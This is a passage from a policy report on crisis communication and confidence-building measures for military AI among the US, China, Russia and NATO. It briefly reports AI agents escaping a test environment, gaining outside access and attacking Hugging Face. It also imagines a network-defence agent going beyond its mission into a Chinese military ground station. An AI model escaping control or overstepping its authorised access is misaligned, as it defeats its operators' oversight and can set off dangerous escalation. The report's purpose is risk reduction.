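| Before the collision | The vessel is out of control; its course; whether it is armed; China may sink it | The destroyer will fire only at this vessel | The warning comes before the harm, and the offer gives up the vessel |
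| Within ten minutes | This is not an attack; all nearby vessels with the same software are stopping | There are casualties; other ships should stay back; the destroyer is holding fire | Each side can watch what the other's ships do |
| Within an hour | The vessel's mission, its last order and when contact failed | What the destroyer saw, and whether Chinese forces were jamming the area | The two accounts should match radar and radio records |
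| Within a day | The United States accepts responsibility and will not use this type of vessel during an inquiry | Who may recover the wreck, and what China expects in return | Both governments have committed themselves in public |

Actions would be more convincing than words. Suppose Beijing at first thinks the collision is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington would call it an accident in 95 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of attacks, hearing that claim should raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 54 per cent. Seeing the United States stop its other vessels would be stronger evidence, because an attacker would want them to keep moving. If the United States would stop them after 80 per cent of accidents and only 10 per cent of attacks, seeing them stop should raise the estimate from 50 to 89 per cent, even without a message.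 The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an incident agreement should specify what each side will do as well as what it will say.

China may have caused the loss of contact by jamming the vessel's radio link, perhaps without knowing that the vessel would keep going without a signal. Each side would then blame the other. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring uncrewed craft to stop or turn away when they lose contact near foreign warships. A navy might object that this would let an opponent halt its uncrewed craft by jamming them, so the rule would probably work only in peacetime and in the early stages of a crisis.

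The wreck could cause a second dispute. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but if it does not cover uncrewed warships, China could claim the right to take this one. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized a small American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. During a crisis, and after several deaths, the United States might not wait that long.

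### Will anyone answer?

CNAS reported in 2024 that the United States and China were not using military communication links like those of the Cold War, and that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore them. Chinese leaders seem to see these links as a reward for good behaviour, whereas American officials think they matter most when relations are bad. A new channel for AI could also go unused.

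Some of the most urgent messages need no reply. The Chinese captain would get information from the red lights, the radio warning and the sight of other vessels stopping even if nobody in Beijing answered the phone. Duty officers may also be more likely than leaders to keep answering their lines during a political dispute, because taking a routine call is not a political gesture.

The Cold War record supports a modest claim for hotlines. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged useful explanations over theirs in 1967. In October 1973, after ten years of using the line, the United States still put its forces on worldwide alert when it feared that Soviet troops would intervene in the Middle East. It is impossible to know how either crisis would have gone without the hotline.

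Connecting an AI channel to regular business might help it last. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) finds that crisis channels and launch notifications still reduce the risk of miscalculation. The board adds that states tend to drop stand-alone measures, and that measures tied to a larger agreement weaken if that agreement collapses. A sensible compromise would be to attach the channel to routine navy-to-navy talks but give it its own legal basis. The 1988 launch agreement is separate from New START and did not expire with it.

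### Can a rule describe what software does?

Nobody can write a rule that covers everything a machine-learning system might do, and a state would not let a rival read the system's code. The collision rules for ships are also hard to put into software because they refer to "good seamanship", which experienced captains understand better than programmers do.

The 1972 agreement avoided a similar problem by regulating what ships did rather than what their captains were thinking. CNAS recommends the same approach for uncrewed craft, and lists position, speed, lights, radio broadcasts and routine behaviour as things a rival can check. A rival can sometimes also see whether a craft carries weapons, but cannot readily check how the craft will respond to an attack. This is a serious weakness in the proposal that autonomous craft should never fire first.

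A rule for software can also be more exact than a rule for people. It might require a craft to stay at least 1,000 metres from foreign warships and to stop after two minutes without contact. Engineers could test whether the craft obeys before deployment, although a system that learned its behaviour from data might still break the rule in unfamiliar conditions. If it did, the other navy would know at once that something was wrong and could ask about it.

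Rules tend to fail when following them puts forces at too great a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre cite prize law, which governed how warships treated merchant vessels for centuries. The law suited ships that spent months out of contact with their governments, much as autonomous craft may operate on their own. In the First World War, submarine crews could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so they began sinking ships without warning. States will probably have their autonomous craft follow rules about distance and signals for as long as these rules do not stop the craft from doing their main job.

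### Does openness expose weaknesses?

A state that describes its systems may help a rival to defeat them. If the United States announced that its vessels always turn away when another ship comes within 1,000 metres, Chinese ships could herd them out of an area. CNAS warns that an opponent may provoke an uncrewed craft to study its programming. Weaker states have more to fear from disclosure, and Chinese experts have long argued that verification favours the stronger side. China also tends to see trust as a condition for confidence-building measures, whereas Western governments hope the measures will create it.

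The measures differ greatly in what they reveal. A rule for avoiding collisions reveals how a craft behaves in encounters that the rival will soon observe anyway, and notice of an exercise reveals only a date and a place. A detailed account of how AI processes early-warning data could show an enemy how to deceive it, so governments are unlikely to provide one. States could therefore begin with encounters and exercises and address nuclear command later. This would make agreement easier, but it would do little about the false warnings and unchecked advice that could mislead a leader directly.

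The UN advisory board adds that transparency alone is no longer enough, partly because disinformation can distort what a state meant to show. If a government published a video of its drone malfunctioning, many people might think it was fake. Giving the other navy the raw radar and radio records privately, soon after the event, would be more persuasive.

### "The AI did it"

A government could use an uncrewed craft to ram a ship on purpose and then blame the software. The claim would often be plausible, because machines do act in ways their owners did not intend. The European Leadership Network cites the recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and gained access to outside computer systems. If states accepted the excuse without question, governments could use uncrewed craft to harass others with few consequences.

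Holding the owner responsible whatever the cause would remove much of the benefit of falsely blaming a malfunction. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must already pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell on northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. An incident agreement could apply the same rule to uncrewed ships and aircraft, and require the owner to withdraw all craft with the same software until it had found the fault. An owner that falsely blamed a malfunction would then have to pay for the damage and lose the use of part of its fleet.

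These measures would not stop a state that had decided to escalate. In the exercise CNAS ran to test its proposals, CBMs looked less useful in a full-blown crisis. Either side might set them aside because sinking or ramming an uncrewed craft can show resolve without killing anyone, which may sometimes be safer than the alternatives. An excuse that neither government fully believes can also give both a reason to stop, provided that nobody has died and each can tell its public that it has not backed down.

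## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government mentioned nuclear weapons when announcing these measures. All of these are political commitments, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping them.

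### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them at a summit in California. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on technology exports. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the talks did not resume while Biden was in office.

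The two countries found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. On 16 November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Earlier that month Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment to human control. The Lima promise was narrower than he had asked for, because it left out the warnings and advice that inform a decision. Each government published the promise in its own account of the meeting, but neither signed anything. Neither is known to have withdrawn it since.

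The promise required little of either side, as neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear use. But it showed that China would discuss AI in nuclear command with the United States at the highest level, even though it had suspended talks on nuclear arms control.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

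### Two accounts of the September summit

The new talks began as part of trade policy. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

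Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents", with no definition | For AI incidents, with no definition |
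| Human control | Not in the passage on AI | Xi and Trump's meeting affirmed that AI must stay under human control |
| Nuclear weapons | Not in the passage on AI | Not in the passage on AI |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A Chinese spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), said only that China respected the American choice. The disagreement is mostly cosmetic, since Washington uses the new term for AI in general, but the term could still cause confusion about what to report. For example, a faulty autopilot on an uncrewed boat could start a naval crisis, but few people would call it a super intelligence.

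The White House also set limits on where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An arrangement between two governments suits that position and leaves the other seven nuclear-armed states out of the channel.

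### Did the November exchange take place?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no clear public evidence that officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent had raised expectations of one in a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He predicted that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

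Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua did not report a session of the two countries' AI dialogue. Five days later, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. The leaders' conversation may have been the only exchange, although officials could also have met without announcing it.

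Military AI came up in Shenzhen, at least by the American account. Bessent described the result on television the next day, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described it broadly as human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", then more narrowly as an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's report contains nothing about military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

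The broad version is hard to believe. Both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human operator may be too slow, and neither country is likely to have agreed to give them up when the presidents talked. The narrow version would presumably cover large conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, so it would apply more widely than the 2024 sentence. It could still be weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The 2024 promise is also firmer for now, because Beijing has confirmed it in its own words and has not done so for Bessent's.

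Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, which did not help the talks either. Bessent insisted that competition over the technology would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could put the understanding in writing.

### What the channel would need

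Bessent's examples of incidents come from civilian AI and cyber security. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he mentioned AI agents that escape control, non-state groups, including those active in cyberspace, and the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese commentary raised similar concerns. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by a social media account of China's state broadcaster, called for a shared definition of "major risk" and for rules on what to report, how soon, and what happens if a government fails to do so. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time in September to settle such details.

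A channel designed for escaped software would not necessarily work for a military accident. Suppose that at 3 p.m. in Washington and 4 a.m. in Beijing, an American AI agent built to defend military networks follows an intruder into a Chinese satellite ground station and begins to shut down programs there. The station handles both ordinary military messages and data from early-warning satellites.

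American officials would first have to decide whether this was serious enough to report. If the threshold were deaths or physical damage, they could stay silent, because there has been none so far. A better threshold would depend on what the system has reached. The two governments could agree to report any unintended AI action that affects nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or early warning, and any loss of control over an armed craft near the other side's forces. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear in September which incidents would qualify, and no definition has appeared since.

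Reporting would also mean admitting that American software was inside a Chinese military network, so a government might prefer to stay silent and hope nobody noticed. The channel would therefore need a short message format for saying that the action was unintended and that the sender is stopping it, without explaining the agent's original mission. The sender would still reveal something, but less than in a full explanation.

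Officials have not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington and Beijing would both need duty officers and translators at all hours. The United States already has such staff at the centre that exchanges missile notifications with Russia. China also exchanges launch notices with Russia, so it should have some staff with relevant experience.

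A reasonable target would be to acknowledge a message within five minutes and send a fuller explanation within an hour or two. The two should have separate deadlines because engineers may need days to find out why an agent misbehaved, and a duty officer who had to wait for them would reply too late to be useful.

The hardest part is connecting the channel to military command. Bessent has no authority over US forces. He Lifeng belongs to China's State Council, while the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If a warning reached only the economic officials who negotiated the channel, it might not get to the Chinese officers watching their early-warning data disappear. The US duty officer would have to be able to reach the unit running the agent and get the agent switched off, and the warning would have to go directly to whoever was interpreting the loss of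 data in China.

### Calls that nobody answered

The two countries already have crisis lines, but their record suggests that getting officials to communicate in a crisis is a bigger problem than equipment. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. The presidents did not use the direct line they had had since 1998, and American diplomats spent hours trying to find an official in Beijing who would speak to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

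Each government had its own forces' account of which aircraft had turned into the other. A faulty drone might leave better records than two pilots did, but its owner would hold most of them, and the other side might not trust those records.

In 2008 the two defence ministries opened their own telephone line. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later blamed the United States for failing to create the right atmosphere.

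In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, attributes such refusals to how the Chinese government makes decisions. She says officials avoid talking to Americans until top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days, and junior officers have little freedom to act. If she is right, a faster phone line would make little difference.

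Political disputes can also cut off communication between the two governments. China cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China would therefore be most inclined to stop using a channel during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two sides would most need it.

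Some precedents are better. The two armed forces resumed high-level contacts at the end of 2023. In September 2024 China told the United States that it was about to test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. That month the American commander for the Indo-Pacific spoke by video with the head of China's southern command. In each case Chinese leaders had time to approve the contact beforehand.

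An AI channel could take advantage of this. If Xi and the Central Military Commission approved a few standard messages in advance, an officer could send "received, we are investigating" or "we did not order this" without first consulting senior officials. Regular tests of the channel would also help. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for routine communication between the two capitals.

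The channel would probably work better for American accidents than for Chinese ones. A warning from Washington about an American software failure can help even if nobody in Beijing replies, but after a Chinese failure the first message has to come from Beijing, where the delays have usually been. American commanders would have to plan for an hour or more of silence and avoid treating it as proof of an attack.

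### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

Two participants in an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue tried to supply some of the missing content before the September summit. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought American and Chinese experts together for this dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It helps to inform the official talks.

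Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or other strategically important infrastructure. People could still order such attacks, but the rule aims to prevent one that no person chose, such as the attack by a malfunctioning, compromised or overzealous agent in the example above.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed several measures:

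- a red line against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons
- another against AI that attacks nuclear command systems autonomously
- protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control"
- a military hotline for AI incidents.

In everything the two governments have agreed so far, each can use the same words to mean a different degree of automation. Jiang's definition would address this weakness. The hotline is meant for a crisis that machines escalate quickly, in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, the other country mistakes the response for an attack, and both retaliate before anyone understands what happened. With a military line, one side could at least tell the other that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The channel agreed in September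 resembles this proposal, but it has no announced connection to the armed forces.

Neither country could verify Sisson's rule or Jiang's second red line, because a cyberattack does not show whether a person started it. Such a promise might even backfire, because if the United States had promised that only people could start these attacks, Chinese officers who found one under way would have more reason to think it deliberate. A state that adopts the rule therefore also needs the hotline, so that it can quickly admit when its software has started an attack.

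Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. Differences in how the two governments organise their work on AI would also be an obstacle. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to discuss AI and nuclear command would have no single American office to contact, and the American official leading the talks is the treasury secretary.

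### Why nuclear questions divide them

The 2024 sentence avoided every major nuclear dispute between the two countries. An agreement about how AI may be used to warn of attacks, choose targets or track missiles would raise most of them.

The United States and China disagree about transparency. Bessent described the purpose of the incident system as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. American officials have long wanted China to explain the size and purpose of its nuclear forces. Chinese officials tend to reply that openness favours the stronger side, and they would rather exchange promises about intentions. The former American officials in Chow's article give them little reason to change their minds, because they recommend AI talks partly as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

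**No first use** is the most important of those promises for Beijing. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it proposed that the P5 make the same pledge to one another by treaty. The United States has declined. It wants allies such as Japan and South Korea to believe that it might use nuclear weapons to defend them, and many American officials doubt that China would keep its pledge in a losing war. The dispute affects how each side interprets AI, because software that finds mobile launchers is more alarming when it belongs to a state that has not ruled out striking first.

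**Missile defence** makes such software even more alarming. In January 2025 Trump announced plans for much larger air and missile defences, the Golden Dome. Suppose, for illustration, that all of China's roughly 620 warheads could reach the United States, that an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, and that defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest. About 12 would get through. If AI-assisted tracking raised the share destroyed on the ground to 97 per cent, only about four would, and China would need some 2,000 warheads to bring the number back to 12.

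Many Chinese warheads could not reach the United States, and nobody knows the real percentages. But the arithmetic gives Chinese planners a reason to build more weapons before the American technology exists.

The United States sees the growth of China's arsenal differently. It has about six times as many usable warheads as China, but it also has to deter Russia, and no treaty now limits any of the three countries' arsenals. China has refused to join negotiated limits while the American and Russian arsenals remain so much larger. In July 2026, China tested another long-range missile over the Pacific, which Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sees as a sign of continuing uncertainty about China's motives.

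Beijing is probably most worried about American use of AI in missile tracking and missile defence, but including these subjects in talks would soon lead to an argument about the Golden Dome and the number of Chinese warheads.

### How much is feasible?

Lonergan thinks both governments see a trade-off between gaining the military advantages of AI and limiting the risks of its role in nuclear decisions. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". She also cites a 2021 Chinese position paper, which warned that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and damage mutual trust. China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, which could make them more interested in discussing escaped AI agents than American sensors that track missiles.

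The dialogue and the channel leave both countries free to develop AI as they like, which limits what the two measures can achieve. That freedom is probably also why Trump could accept them, even though he was reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

Perry World House is more hopeful in a paper that launched a research project in November 2026. It doubts that Cold War arms control can be rebuilt for three major nuclear powers, but suggests that AI in the nuclear field may be easier to agree on than other nuclear or AI questions. Governments are already worried about AI, which gives them a reason to talk that warhead numbers no longer provide.

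Perry World House disputes the usual objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last, on the grounds that armed forces take years to absorb the technology. It adds that private companies' involvement can help, because their testing standards are already partly public and an agreement could refer to them without exposing classified programmes.

The reply is convincing for early-warning networks and nuclear command, which governments replace slowly, but weaker for cyber operations. No armed force had to adopt OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face, and a similar accident could reach a military network. An agreement on nuclear command could therefore stay useful for years while the list of reportable incidents needed revising every few months, which is a good reason to keep the two in separate documents.

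Perry World House also observes that governments have readily disavowed AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Trump and Xi could start by repeating the 2024 sentence in a joint text issued in both their names, which would not require either to reveal anything or give up a weapon. They could then instruct their armed forces to connect duty officers to the incident channel. This would test their intentions better, because Beijing would have to let officers answer before the leadership has decided what to say.

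## What can still be done between Russia and NATO?

Russia and the United States no longer have a treaty limiting their nuclear forces, but they still warn each other of missile launches and have working hotlines. Russia and NATO also keep an emergency channel. Any measure on military AI in Europe will probably have to build on these remaining arrangements, because the war in Ukraine has blocked nearly everything more ambitious.

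### How New START ended

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear-capable bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to a commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, this reduced the treaty to good-faith promises about numbers.

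In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. The United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Officials had reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement, but *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that neither president had approved it and that it might not have included verification. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov then told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

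In October 2026, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the two governments had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings at multilateral events, RIA Novosti reported. A month later, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no date, and Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

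For military AI, losing New START's data and notices may matter more than losing its limits. Software that searches satellite images for signs of an attack needs a baseline of normal activity. Suppose it detects six Russian missiles leaving their base. Under the treaty, an American analyst might have had a notice that they were going for repair. Without one, the analyst might not be able to tell that movement from the start of a wartime dispersal.

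Better image analysis cannot replace all of this information. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, expects satellites to be adequate for counting missiles and launchers but not warheads (*After the New START Treaty*, 2025). If 100 missiles could each carry one to four warheads, a perfect missile count would still leave the number of warheads anywhere between 100 and 400.

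The treaty also banned interference with the satellites and other equipment that each side used to check compliance. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that this ban reassured both sides that nobody was attacking their early-warning systems. Analysts now have more reason to suspect an attack when a warning satellite stops working.

### What still works

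| Arrangement | What it provides | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russian hotlines | Urgent messages between governments | Working, according to Russia |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of unidentified objects on warning systems, or of interference with those systems, if there is a risk of nuclear war | No expiry date; recent use unknown |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | Working, according to Russia |
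| Strategic exercise agreement, 1989 | 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year | Still observed, according to Russia |
| Vienna Document, latest version 2011 | Data on conventional forces, notice of exercises, inspections and consultations | Russia stopped sending its annual data in 2023 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights, with images available to all parties | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members remain |
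| Russia-NATO emergency channel | Urgent contact between Russia and the alliance | In use when needed, according to Russia |

Most of the recent evidence comes from Russian officials. Vesti reported that in June 2026 Ryabkov said the hotlines worked and Russia did not intend to dismantle the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises. In August, according to RT, the Russian foreign ministry confirmed that Russia still exchanged launch notices with the United States, but rejected a call by the United States and 40 other countries for all states to give a day's notice of launches. Russia considered the call legally unsound and aimed at states that had no such agreement.

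The notification system has also worked during the war. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington about 30 minutes earlier through the nuclear risk reduction centres, although it did not believe it was required to do so for a missile of that range. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received a warning shortly before the launch.

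Russia has much less contact with NATO. In October 2021, after NATO expelled Russian diplomats, Russia suspended its mission to the alliance and the work of NATO's military liaison mission in Moscow. But Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said in October 2026 that an emergency channel existed and that Russia used it when necessary, according to Vesti. The same report mentioned a French plan for a direct line to Moscow. In November, NATO's top commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, called for keeping such channels open to prevent misunderstandings, Vesti reported.

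The **Vienna Document** requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks or set numbers of other heavy equipment. It suits military AI poorly because 500 operators could fly thousands of drones without reaching any of these thresholds. Even before Russia stopped sending data, the document had failed when it was most needed. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedures to demand an explanation of the Russian troops on its border, and Russia did not attend the meeting.

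Under **Open Skies**, personnel from the observed country flew on each mission and every member could obtain the images, so both sides in a dispute could rely on the same pictures. Such evidence has become more valuable since AI made images easier to fake. Commercial satellites provide far more images, but without that shared proof of where they came from.

### Drones, radars and bombers

Armed forces are already using AI in the war in Ukraine, which has damaged parts of Russia's nuclear deterrent. The evidence seldom shows how much AI contributed.

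| Subject | Established | Claimed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Russian air bases, June 2025 | Ukrainian drones disabled bombers that can carry nuclear weapons | Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots |
| Attack on a warning radar at Armavir, May 2024 | Satellite images showed damage | How far it weakened Russia's early warning; whether the drones used AI |
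| Attack on a radar near Orsk, May 2024 | Ukrainian sources said they had sent a drone about 1,800 kilometres to reach it | Whether it did any damage |
| Russian drones over Poland, September 2025 | About 20 entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some down | Whether Russia sent them there on purpose |
| NATO's use of AI | In 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets | Whether it has any nuclear role |

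Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States before the attack on the bombers. Wan points out that Russia could still have suspected Western involvement. This matters because Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use against a non-nuclear state that attacks with the support of a nuclear-armed one. The doctrine also covers attacks on critical facilities, which could include warning radars, if their loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Russia did not respond to any of these attacks with nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of where its threshold lies.

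AI could make such suspicions harder to dispel. If Ukraine struck another radar, Russian officers might ask whether an American program had found the target or planned the route. American officials might not know either if Ukrainian analysts had combined commercial images, allied intelligence and their own software. Russian planners may also assume that NATO's new system can track mobile nuclear launchers, even if nobody has used it for that.

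### Perimetr and Poseidon

If Perimetr, the Soviet-built retaliation system, passed launch authority to the officers in its bunker, they would fire command rockets that would fly over Russia and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces said in 2011 that the system was on combat duty, but outsiders do not know its current rules.

In July 2025 former President Dmitry Medvedev invoked the "Dead Hand", the Western nickname for Russia's Perimetr system, during an argument with Trump on social media. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Nothing suggests that Russia had changed Perimetr's status, but an unexplained automated system can clearly be useful for making threats.

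Perimetr's designers may have intended it partly to calm a crisis. A leader who trusts the system to retaliate even if Moscow is destroyed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. However, a cyberattack that cut the links to the General Staff could satisfy one of Perimetr's conditions for passing on launch authority. This alone should not set off the system, but it would remove one of the few safeguards when it is most needed.

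The danger with Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, is that governments might agree to stop fighting while it is still travelling and be unable to recall it. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, it would take more than four days to cover its reported range of 10,000 kilometres, so its autonomy would not force anyone to decide in minutes. Putin announced a successful test of its nuclear power unit in October 2025, but information about its range, speed and warhead still comes largely from Russian claims and press reports.

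New START did not automatically cover Russia's Poseidon drone. Liang reports that Thomas DiNanno, the senior US arms control official, wants a future agreement to take account of Russia's novel systems as well as its older ones. Before any such agreement, Russia could reduce concern about Poseidon by explaining how it would recall or disable one after launch, or by keeping warheads off the drones in peacetime, though rivals would have difficulty confirming either.

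### What each government will accept

Russia argues that existing international law is adequate for military AI and prefers to keep discussion in the established Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The United States also opposes global rules. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that both countries voted against two UN resolutions on the subject. Neither position rules out narrow bilateral measures, and the measures Russia has kept are also narrow and bilateral.

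France and Britain are more willing to endorse voluntary international principles and have made the same broad promise of human control as the United States did in 2022. They are less flexible about their own arsenals, which Russia wants any future agreement to take into account. Macron plans to enlarge the French arsenal, and Perry World House notes that the plan comes with a policy of "forward deterrence", meant to strengthen the security of other European states.

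In its 2022 strategy, NATO calls Russia the most serious direct threat to its members but says it is willing to keep communicating with Moscow to manage risks. Russia has set conditions for broader talks. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that a full dialogue on strategic stability would require a change in American policy towards Russia, among other things, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He also saw signs that Washington was willing to discuss parts of the subject.

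### Keep the notices going

Continuing the launch notices would be politically easy because Russia and the United States have exchanged them throughout the war. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, called them essential even without New START. The notices should become more useful as software does more of the screening of radar and satellite data.

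The two sides could also notify each other of more kinds of launch. The Oreshnik warning is a useful precedent for intermediate-range missiles, which the 1988 agreement leaves out. Tests of Poseidon and of American missile defences would be harder to add because each side is secretive about them. The Deep Cuts Commission proposes extending launch notices to all five nuclear-weapon states, which would cover French and British submarine missiles. Russia's response to the 41 countries suggests that a quiet technical proposal would do better than a public appeal.

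The next step would be notice of large drone exercises. The European Leadership Network wants the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to consider how its existing measures should cover exercises and incidents involving AI, without asking states for details of their nuclear systems. A full revival of the Vienna Document depends on the war in Ukraine, because Russia is unlikely to share data on forces fighting there, but voluntary notices might be possible regardless. In September 2025, Belarus allowed foreign observers, including American officers, to watch part of a joint exercise with Russia.

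### Add uncrewed craft to the incident agreements

A 1973 protocol extended some of the protections in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to civilian ships. A second protocol could cover uncrewed ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union signed similar agreements with Britain in 1986, France in 1989 and several other NATO members, and these could be extended in the same way. The Baltic states have no such agreements from that period because they were not yet independent, although some of the riskiest encounters with Russia now happen near their coasts.

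When Russian drones entered Poland in 2025, Belarus warned the Polish armed forces that drones were coming, and Poland's top general later confirmed the warning. Belarus said electronic jamming had sent them off course. Whether or not that was true, Poland could check the warning on radar within minutes. A formal rule could require a similar message whenever an operator loses control of a drone near a border.

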